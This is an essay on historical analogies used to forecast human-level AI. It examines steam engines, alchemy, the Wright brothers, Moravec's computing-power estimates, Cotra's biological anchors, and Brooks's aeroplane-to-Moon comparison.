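LeCun's historical claim is only partly right. His best example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built a successful one in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Still, Newcomen had some science to work from. His engine used atmospheric pressure to push down a piston, and Otto von Guericke had already shown how strong that pressure is.

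The aeroplane also fits fairly well, since the Wright brothers flew before engineers had a theory good enough for designing wings. The other examples are weaker, so although devices sometimes come before their theory, "almost always" is too strong. The telescope appeared in 1608, and within three years Johannes Kepler had explained how its lenses form an image, building on centuries of work in optics. Radio did come before information theory, as LeCun says, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone produced them on purpose. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, about a decade before engineers built general-purpose electronic computers.

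The list also has a selection effect, because it leaves out devices that people tried to build without a theory and never got to work. This does not weaken LeCun's case against giving up neural networks, which already worked, but it matters when others use his list to argue that present methods will reach human-level AI. Attempts to give machines an ability that none yet has could succeed without a theory, as the steam engine did, or fail, as the alchemists' attempts to make gold did.

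### Did alchemists fail for lack of a theory?

Alchemists did have theories. Many of them held that all metals consist of two principles, called mercury and sulphur, in different proportions. If that were true, changing the proportions could turn lead into gold. Some scientists also practised alchemy. Synced (2017) names Isaac Newton among the pioneers whose physics and chemistry replaced it, but Newton practised it for decades.

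This history fits Dreyfus's complaint, that researchers were relying on a false theory, better than Rahimi's, that they had no good theory. But it doesn't show that the alchemists failed because they lacked understanding. Lead and gold differ in their atomic nuclei, which chemical reactions do not change. An alchemist with a perfect knowledge of chemistry would have known to stop trying to make gold, but he could not have made it either.

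Alchemists never made gold, but they succeeded at other things with no better theory. They improved distillation and learned to make strong acids, and chemists adopted both. In 1669 Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while looking for the philosopher's stone in urine. A few decades later the ruler of Saxony held a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, captive to make him produce gold. Böttger failed, but he helped work out how to make hard porcelain, a Chinese product that Europeans had long been unable to copy. Nobody then understood the chemistry of porcelain, but he and his colleagues succeeded by trying different clays and firing temperatures. Trial and error could work because porcelain can be made in a kiln, whereas no method available to alchemists could turn lead into gold.

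In Bartha's terms, alchemy lacks the prior association that a sceptic needs, because the same man worked with equally little theory towards two goals and reached one of them. Enthusiasts can point to the porcelain and sceptics to the gold, but to know which one human-level AI resembles, we would have to know what it requires and whether present methods can supply it.

### What a missing theory leaves unknown

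Researchers still understand neural networks poorly. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks that each perform a simple algorithmic task and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC offers them as hard test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. Large language models have many billions of parameters. Complete understanding is a demanding standard, and a partial account may be enough for many purposes. But if networks this small are still a challenge, the abilities of language models can hardly have depended on anyone fully understanding them, so the lack of a theory is a poor reason to predict that the models will fail at the next task.

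The lack of a theory is a reason to doubt precise predictions. Long before thermodynamics, steam engineers measured how much water an engine could raise for each bushel of coal. They could compare designs and see the figures improving, but they could not say where the improvement would have to stop. Carnot's theory later implied a maximum, which depends on the temperatures between which an engine works. Developers of language models are in a similar position to the early engineers. They can use small models to estimate how much better a larger one will be at predicting text, but they have no accepted theory of which new abilities will follow or where the gains will end.

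Without a theory it is also hard to tell how reliable a working method is. Windows on Theory compares early cryptography to alchemy as well. Before Shannon gave the subject a mathematical basis, a cipher's designer could often say little more than that nobody had broken it yet. The Vigenère cipher had a reputation as unbreakable for centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863. Developers face the same uncertainty about a language model that has passed every test so far.

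Forecasts made without a theory should allow for a wide range of outcomes, whether the forecaster is hopeful or sceptical. In 1957 nobody knew how much computing power it would take to beat the world chess champion. Simon assumed that ten years of progress would be enough, while Dreyfus later assumed that no amount of progress in digital computers would be. Both wrote as if they knew the answer, though neither had a way to work it out.

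## Birds and aeroplanes

Hans Moravec, a graduate student in Stanford University's AI laboratory, tried to work out how much computing power a thinking machine would need. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) he compared AI with the aeroplane, which he thought had needed powerful engines more than good theory. Other writers use the aeroplane to argue that machines can think because brains do, or that a thinking machine need not work like a brain. All these arguments depend on what happened in a few years around 1900.

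### How engineers learned to fly

In 1799, about a century before the first powered aeroplane flew, the English landowner George Cayley drew a craft with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate device to push it along. He later built gliders, but he never had an engine light enough to power one.

By the 1890s engines were much lighter. In 1894 the machine-gun inventor Hiram Maxim ran an enormous steam-powered flying machine along a track in Kent. It produced so much lift that it broke the guard rails holding it down, and he had to shut off the steam. Maxim had no good way to control it in the air. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, steering by shifting his weight, before he died in a crash.

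Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, decided that control was the main problem. Wilbur told a meeting of engineers in Chicago in September 1901 that people already knew how to build adequate wings and light enough engines, but not how to balance and steer. He overstated what people knew about wings. The brothers' glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan, and tested up to 200 small model wings in it.

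The Wright brothers used the results of their wind tunnel tests to design their 1902 glider, the first that a pilot could properly control in pitch, roll and yaw. They made hundreds of glides in it before turning to the engine. No manufacturer would supply the engine they wanted, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the brothers made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles without landing.

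The Wright brothers' best-funded rival was Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the US War Department. His aeroplane had a much more powerful engine than theirs, but it fell into the Potomac River at launch on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. People still disagree about whether the launching catapult or a weak structure was to blame.

### What people expected before the first flight

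On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the *New York Times* printed an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand if the bird started with no wings. From this, the writer reckoned that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The editorial was sarcastic, so we shouldn't treat the figure as a considered estimate, but it is an early example of estimating how long an invention will take from how long evolution took.

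In *The Independent* of 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first flight, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his time and an astronomer, asked whether flight might be "one of that great class of problems with which man can never cope". He posed this as a question, though lists of failed dismissals tend to present it as a flat denial. In the same essay, he doubted that anyone could build a flying machine from the materials and power sources then known, but thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let people fly from continent to continent.

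Newcomb accepted that flight was possible but rejected the available method. One of his reasons was that weight grows faster than wing area. Doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. This is correct, and it makes very large aircraft difficult to build, but it doesn't show that a machine carrying one person would be too heavy to fly. Newcomb also objected that a flying machine would fall as soon as it stopped, but pilots keep aeroplanes moving until they have landed.

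Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. At a dinner of the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He said this mistake had made him avoid predictions ever since. Other accounts of the remark differ. In legal testimony in 1912, he said he had predicted that flight would not come within the brothers' lifetime, while Orville's biographer Fred Kelly gives a thousand years. In all these accounts, he was discouraged by the 1901 glider and expected a long wait.

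Wilbur knew as much about the problem as almost anyone alive, so his mistake shows that an expert can badly overestimate how long a technology will take, even when he is about to build it himself. But people remember the remark because the Wrights succeeded. Hardly anyone quotes the inventors who expected to fly soon and never did. Leading experts can also be too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was about chess.

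### Birds as proof that flight is possible

The simplest argument from flight is that brains prove thinking is possible, just as birds prove flying is. Moravec strengthened it by pointing out that evolution produced intelligence more than once, as it did flight in birds, bats and insects. An octopus can work out how to get a lobster out of a corked bowl, although its last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra, with only a primitive nerve net. Crows solve problems with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. If such different brains can support clever behaviour, intelligence probably doesn't depend on anything unique to mammals.

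These examples fall short of human-level intelligence, and people are still the only clear case of it. One case is enough to prove that such intelligence is possible, but proving that digital computers could have it also requires the further premise in Turing's argument.

The evidence that birds also taught engineers how to fly is less clear. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had studied earlier flying machines, that he had watched buzzards and thought they recovered their balance by twisting their wing tips. The gliders he built with his brother Orville steered in a similar way, with cables that twisted the wings. But Orville wrote in 1941 that he could think of nothing they had first learned from birds. He compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows how the trick works.

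The argument from birds doesn't support any particular date for a machine's arrival. Birds flew long before there were people, so anyone in 1500 had the same proof that flight was possible as the Wrights did. Evidence that stays the same for centuries can't be used to predict when engineers will succeed. Newcomb and the *New York Times* also knew about birds, and this did not help their forecasts about aeroplanes.

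### A machine need not copy nature

Early inventors often tried to fly by flapping, as birds do, but the aeroplane succeeded with fixed wings. Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, drew a general lesson from this in *Computers Then and Now* (1967), the Turing Award lecture he gave that August and published the following January. He thought that engineers who had taken inspiration from animals had "usually been misled", because animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles.

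Wilkes was discussing machines that assemble goods in factories, though writers on AI cite the remark as a comment on thinking machines. AI researchers had begun to build robots that handled objects, and he doubted that their approach was right for industry. He expected assembly lines with rows of computer-controlled machines that would look more like machine tools than fingers and thumbs. Many later factory robots, which hold a welding torch or a simple gripper, fit this description fairly well.

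The history of flight supports Wilkes on flapping but not on curved wings. Lilienthal studied the wings of storks and in 1889 published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He gave his gliders wings with a curved cross-section, and the Wrights did the same. Engineers kept the shape of a bird's wing but not its flapping, and nobody could be sure beforehand that this was right. Neural networks similarly borrow the brain's connected units but ignore most of the rest of its biology. Researchers who had followed Wilkes's advice strictly might never have tried them.

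The comparison works better as a reply to people who think a machine must match the brain's design. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used it this way in "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" (2021) to answer the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Theo Pavlidis made an argument of this kind, based on our ignorance of the brain.

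Kokotajlo replied that evolution tends to produce complex, mysterious and efficient designs even when a simple and wasteful one would work nearly as well. If so, the brain would look much the same whether AI was easy or hard to build, and its appearance is almost no evidence about which is true. Suppose the brain had a 99% chance of looking this complex if AI is hard, and a 95% chance if it is easy. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI is hard should raise that to 51% after seeing how complex the brain is.

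A bird grows from an egg, feeds itself, heals its injuries and reproduces. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could do none of this, but it could fly. Anyone who had insisted on understanding feathers, muscles and embryos before building an aeroplane would have waited a very long time.

The strength of the analogy, however, depends on what the machine is meant to do. The Wrights wanted to carry a person through the air, and most of a bird's complexity was irrelevant to that. They would have failed if they had tried to match everything birds do in the air, since even a modern airliner can't land on a twig. Human-level AI requires a long list of abilities, and some of the brain's complexity may exist because it serves them. Kokotajlo's argument is strong against someone who merely points to the brain's complexity, but weaker against someone who can say which abilities depend on which parts of the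 brain.

### Moravec's forecast from computing power

Moravec used flight to argue that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. Without enough power for its weight, he wrote, an aircraft is "heartbreakingly difficult" to build, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers could then learn aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes and improving them. He compared AI researchers to people trying to build an aircraft without an engine. They spent their time looking for clever shortcuts because their computers were too slow to try anything else. In a companion paper, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he admitted that after thirty years and a great deal of work, human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

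His forecast has three steps:

1. **Estimate the brain's computation.** He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change about a thousand times a second. Multiplying these gives 40 × 10¹² bits a second.
2. **Compare it with a computer.** He put the KA-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories, at no more than about 10⁷ bits a second. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of a few million, which he rounded to a million.
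3. **Extend the trend.** A machine somewhat less powerful than the KA-10 cost about $1,000 in 1976, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected it to buy the equivalent of a million by 1986, "putting human equivalence within reach".

He checked the factor of a million using vision. The human eye sends a million signals to the brain and can refresh them about ten times a second, and he supposed that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations, one after another, on each image. That makes 10,000 operations on a million-point image every second. The KA-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of at least 1.6 million.

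Moravec's date of 1986 depended on his assumption that the new market for microprocessors would cut the price of computing a hundredfold in the first five years. His own data showed the price falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate the thousandfold fall he needed would take until 1991.

Even the hardware did not arrive on time. Moravec put the KA-10's speed at about a million instructions a second, so a million of them would perform 10¹² a second. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could perform at most just under 2 × 10⁹ arithmetic operations a second, which made it some 500 times too slow. It cost more than ten million dollars, which was more than ten times too expensive.

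Moravec's essay drew an immediate reply, which comes from the files of John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, and holds that existing computers might manage it with good enough programs. It concedes that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase.

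The reply also rejected Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. By Moravec's figures, the KA-10 could run all thousand operations on one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have shown it working slowly.

This is a good objection to the idea that only speed was missing. It is weaker against Moravec's other claim, that more computing power helps researchers discover methods. Nobody can compare hundreds of methods on thousands of images if each image takes two days. AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising images in 2012 won many researchers over to deep learning, trained on 1.2 million images in about a week on two graphics cards. Training it required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a computer doing a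 million a second would have needed more than 10,000 years.

Moravec later moved his dates. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10¹³ operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would reach the required level in the 2020s. These forecasts were much more accurate about hardware. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could perform more than 10¹³ simple operations a second, well before the book's date of 2030.

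Human-level AI did not arrive with the graphics card, and readers disagree about whether Moravec had said it would. Some take him to mean only that research could properly begin once the hardware was available, while others point to a passage in *Mind Children* headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The forecast largely succeeded if it was about computers, but if it was about AI, its deadline has not quite passed.

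### Did flight have to wait for better engines?

Moravec's example of an underpowered aircraft was Langley's steam-powered machine, but it is a poor one. Langley's steam-driven models flew well. In 1896 one of them covered more than half a mile with nobody on board. The machine that fell into the Potomac was a larger one with a petrol engine, and it had plenty of power. A comparison of approximate figures for machines that carried people makes the difficulty clear:

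| Machine | Power | Horsepower per 100 lb, with crew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim's steam machine, 1894 | 360 hp | 4.5 | Broke its guard rails; no controlled flight |
| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 hp | 7 | Fell into the river twice |
| The Wrights' Flyer, 1903 | 12 hp | 1.6 | Flew 852 feet |
| Gossamer Condor, 1977 | 0.35 hp | 0.2 | Flew a figure of eight over about a mile |

The machine that flew had by far the least power for its weight of the three early machines. The Wrights succeeded because they had better wings, better propellers and a way to control the machine. They still needed an engine, and one lighter than the steam engines of Cayley's time. Moravec was therefore right that power was necessary, but others had enough of it years earlier and still failed.

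The Gossamer Condor is an even bigger problem for Moravec's argument. A cyclist, Bryan Allen, powered it by pedalling. In 1976 Moravec had mentioned attempts at human-powered flight as another example of how hard it is to fly without power, but a team led by the engineer Paul MacCready succeeded the following year, using modern materials and an extremely light, slow design. The power that an aeroplane needs therefore falls as engineers learn more about building aeroplanes.

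Once engines were good enough, the remaining problems arguably took only about a decade to solve, from Maxim's test in 1894 to the first flight. This gives some support to the view that the necessary ideas come fairly quickly once there is enough power. But it is a single case, and we know only in hindsight that engines were nearly good enough in 1894.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough forecast like Moravec's in a 2020 draft report. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, a later essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes this as AI that brings about a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. Her main change was to count the computation needed to train a system, whereas Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run one. A neural network before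 training is much like a newborn baby, which has a brain but can't do a job.

She did not know which biological quantity was the right guide to the cost of training, so she used several, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What Cotra took as a guide | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
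| Neural network | Training a network that does about as much computation as a brain when it runs | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since they first evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The lifetime figure assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Both numbers are rough, and estimates of the brain's speed alone range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

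The neural-network anchor has three versions, which differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might wait months. Longer waits make each training example require more computation, so Cotra's estimates rise steeply with the length of the task.

To turn a quantity of computation into a date, she projected how much developers would spend, how cheap computing would become, and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount they needed. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that spending doubles every two years, that computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, and that better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years. These rates are close to the ones Cotra used for the near future. Together they close the gap by 0.5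 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year. If *R* is the number of operations required with the methods of 2020, and *A* is the number in the largest training run of that year, then:

years to wait = log₂(*R* / *A*) / 1.3

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If transformative AI required 10³⁴, near the middle of Cotra's range, the gap would be a factor of 10¹¹, or about 36.5 doublings. Closing it would take 28 years, so transformative AI would arrive in 2048. Cotra's own model uses probability distributions instead of single numbers, and it slows the growth of spending once projects become enormous. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and wrote that the change came mostly from thinking and talking about the question more, and less from events in the world.

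The biological anchors do little to narrow the forecast date. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times larger than the lifetime anchor, a difference of more than forty years at 1.3 doublings a year. The model's median therefore depends heavily on Cotra's judgement about how to weight the anchors.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected forecasts of human-level AI based on the number of operations the brain performs in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, so the brain's operations are no better a guide. He thinks forecasters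 find the comparison of operations persuasive only because they know so little about how either a brain or a future AI would use them.

The comparison with watts goes too far. If a problem takes a certain number of steps to solve, a machine that can't perform them in the time allowed will fail, whatever it is made of. Energy has no such direct connection to the problem. Neural networks have also improved greatly as developers gave them more computation. So the amount of computation matters, but Yudkowsky can accept this and still deny that we can work out from the brain how much a machine will need. Engine power matters to aeroplanes too, but the Wrights could not have worked out what to build from the power of a pigeon.

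The argument that machines needn't copy nature also weakens forecasts based on computing power. If an AI can work differently from a brain, it may also need far more or far less computation. People who use Wilkes's point to dismiss the brain's complexity therefore can't assume that an AI would need to match the brain's speed.

Yudkowsky expects estimates such as Cotra's to be too high because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that new methods do not simply reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. He calculates that, under her assumption, someone using the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any deep learning achievement of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He finds this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only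 beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software would have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But he added that the old software would not play as well as modern programs on any realistic amount of hardware. Software therefore mattered more for reaching the modern level, and a single rate of improvement can't describe both comparisons.

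Defenders of Cotra's model answer that she never claimed developers would build AI the way the anchors describe. In their view, she estimated what it would cost to build AI by training a brain-sized model with known methods, and someone may well find a cheaper way. This is reasonable, but if a cheaper way is more likely than a more expensive one, her estimate is biased towards late dates and should not be used as the middle of the forecast.

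Yudkowsky also observes that a 2020 report's median forecast of 2050 fits a joke attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. The joke doesn't fit the history of AI very well, since Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and Moravec predicted in 1976 that machines would reach human equivalence in ten years.

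### Which of Cotra's figures were wrong?

Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judges that most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of how fast methods improve, and quotes her on how little research she had put into it. The only study available measured progress in recognising images, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower.

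In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a much faster rate for language models, with the computation needed to train one to a given level halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed for a task by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. In the simplified model, the faster rate closes the gap by 2.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3, which moves the date from 2048 to 2035.

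*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the diagnosis, arguing that estimating the computation needed for human-level AI was the hard part of the task and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo has praised her model, but when he used it he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation needed.

This disagreement is hard to settle because a forecaster can get an earlier date from the simplified model by changing either the rate of improvement or the requirement. If we keep Cotra's slow rate but lower the requirement from 10³⁴ operations to 10²⁹, the date is again 2035, so we can't tell from the date alone which number was wrong. Evidence about the rate favours Alexander, since researchers can measure it on existing models, but nobody can measure the requirement until somebody has met it.

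The same freedom makes it hard to know how much the model contributed to a forecast. One forecaster entered his own figures in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers. The spreadsheet is useful for showing where two people disagree, but they have to get their numbers from elsewhere.

GPT-4, released in 2023, provides a partial test of the lowest anchor. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times the lifetime figure, and it did not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023. This doesn't refute Cotra, who gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. Her median can't be checked until much later, so Alexander's verdict on it is also a forecast.

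### How the Wrights knew what engine they needed

The Wrights calculated how much power their machine would need, and their estimate was about right. They used wind-tunnel measurements, rather than measurements of birds, to work out the machine's drag at flying speed, and concluded that they needed an engine of about eight horsepower. Taylor's engine gave them twelve. They could do this calculation because they already had a theory of the forces on a wing, a tested glider and a precise idea of what the machine had to do.

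Moravec and Cotra based their forecasts on the brain because they had no such calculation for AI. Such forecasts may still be better than a guess. The history of flight supports the claim that human-level AI is possible, and it is a good answer to the claim that a machine must first reproduce the complexity of the brain. It also suggests that enough computing power is necessary, but it gives little support to the prediction that AI will arrive when computers reach a level of power estimated from biology. A forecaster who looked only at horsepower could have expected Maxim to fly in 1894 and would have favoured Langley in 1903.

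## Ladders, aeroplanes and rockets to the Moon

Someone who climbs a tree gets nearer to the Moon but can't reach it by climbing. Some sceptics think progress in AI research is like this. They accept that each new system is better than the last, but expect the approach to fall short of human-level AI however long developers keep improving it.

### The first man up the tree

Hubert Dreyfus compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the Moon in his 1965 paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The anthology editors Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus parodied their optimism by writing that, under this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim "tangible progress toward flight ...". Climbing a 20-metre tree shortens the journey by about a twenty-millionth. Dreyfus's example from AI was a program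 that answered questions about baseball in a very limited vocabulary. The anthology had called it an "important initial step" towards discovering how people understand language.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes a version that Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey up a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". The 1965 paper thanks Stuart for suggestions, so the idea may have been his from the start. Hubert called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so they count even a trivial improvement as progress. Mitchell gives later examples, such as IBM's description of its Watson system as a first step into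 a new era of computing.

Dreyfus was right about the baseball program. It followed hand-written rules, while today's language models descend from neural networks, a separate line of work. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) recounts that by 1971 the field had largely turned to hand-written rules instead. AI researchers have therefore spent years on the wrong approach at least once, and most of them thought at the time that it was the right one.

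Dreyfus also considered that AI's slow progress might be like that of a spacecraft approaching the speed of light, which needs more and more energy for each small gain in speed but keeps gaining. In that case, more money and computing power would still bring some progress, whereas if AI research were like climbing a tree to reach the Moon, they would eventually bring none. Slowing progress fits both explanations, so it can't show by itself that researchers are using the wrong method.

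### Brooks's flight to the Moon

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expanded the old story about ladders into a history of flight. Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, matches the two histories like this:

| Flight | AI |
|---|---|
| Balloons, tethered kites and gliders | AI research from 1956 |
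| An engine light enough for powered flight | Deep learning, from about 2010 |
| The Moon | Human-level AI |
| Rockets | A method that nobody has invented |
| The depth of Earth's gravity well | The unknown difficulty of human-level AI |

Brooks expects today's AI to change war, trade and ordinary life as much as aviation did, and in ways nobody can foresee. He also expects AI technology to change a great deal, since no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903. But he thinks that a hundred years of improving its basic design would not produce human-level intelligence. That will take the equivalent of rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but use "a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

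Among planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. Brooks thinks that if Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and that if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be able to.

The rocket equation shows how quickly the problem gets worse. If a rocket has to reach speed *v* and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, then:

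mass at launch / mass that reaches orbit = e^(*v*/*u*)

A low orbit around Earth requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres a second, and the exhaust of a very good chemical engine leaves at about 4.4. If we ignore air resistance and the extra effort of the climb, a rocket's mass at launch must be about 6 times the mass that reaches orbit. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the speed needed for orbit would double, which would square the ratio to about 35. On a planet four times as wide as Earth, the ratio would be about 1,200. The mass that reaches orbit includes the empty tanks and engines, so even a ratio of 35 leaves very little for passengers.

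Engineers can do this calculation because they know Earth's gravity and what fuels can do. Brooks argues that nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI, and that a modest difference in them could separate a hard project from a hopeless one. This is a good reason to be uncertain but a poor reason to expect a long wait, because the problem might also turn out to be easy.

If the analogy is taken literally, the history of flight is more encouraging than Brooks suggests. He is uneasy about forecasts that put human-level AI two, three or seven decades away. Yet people landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. If deep learning's breakthrough around 2010 corresponds to that flight, the same interval would put human-level AI around 2076. Rockets also existed long before aeroplanes, and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation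 with a plan for space travel in 1903, the year the Wrights flew. The method that eventually works for AI may likewise already exist in a primitive form.

Aeroplanes helped people reach the Moon, although they couldn't fly there. Three aircraft manufacturers, Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas, built the stages of the Saturn V rocket, and a fourth, Grumman, built the lunar lander. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells the same story with Mount Everest in place of the tree, but adds the opposite warning that people can also waste effort by attacking the real problem directly when work on neighbouring problems would have revealed its key parts.

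### An analogy chosen to fit a belief

Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. He reports that in surveys of experts he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person.

If Brooks would have found a suitable analogy whether or not his belief was true, then finding one is no evidence for the belief. The history of technology contains an analogy for almost any forecast. An enthusiast could choose the Atlantic instead of the Moon. In 1919, sixteen years after the Wrights flew 852 feet, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in an aeroplane that worked on the same principles. Both histories are accurate, but we can't tell from either whether human-level AI needs only improvements to existing technology, as the Atlantic crossing did, or a different technology, as the Moon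 did.

Brooks could still be right, but the admission means that the analogy only explains his view, and his other reasons have to support it. Brooks (2017) thought human-level AI possible in principle, but saw research stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models now write and correct much longer programs using deep learning, the aeroplane in his analogy. At least one of his signs that AI had far to go has therefore disappeared without the new kind of technology that the rocket represents.

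### What would stop the aeroplane?

Every version of the argument needs a barrier that the present method cannot cross. An aeroplane can't reach the Moon because its wings need air for lift and its engines need oxygen from the air, so neither works above the atmosphere. Better wings and engines of the same kind don't help. High costs and slow progress are not barriers in this sense. A sceptic who makes this argument about AI therefore has to identify a barrier that better versions of current methods could not cross.

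Another difference, according to a reader who commented on Brooks's essay, is that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, while developers could build many useful machines on the way from present AI to human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once thought that living things made their substances with a vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more of those substances.

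Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in mid-2024 that there is a barrier. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". One definition they mention of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any person.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people misread the scaling laws, which describe how much better language models get at predicting text with more data and computing power, but not which new abilities will follow. They leaned towards the view that models learn only the tasks in their training data, because language models did badly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. If that is right, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.

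They also expected a shortage of data. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but they thought its transcripts would yield far less text than Meta had already used to train its language model Llama 3, because so little of the video is usable speech. And they warned that a trend can stop without notice, as the growth in aeroplane speeds did in the 1970s.

That last example shows a plateau rather than a barrier. Airlines chose to save fuel instead of flying faster, and Concorde still carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. A shortage of data can also ease if developers find something else for models to learn from. Only the claim that models can't go beyond the tasks in their training data describes a barrier comparable to the lack of air that keeps an aeroplane from reaching the Moon.

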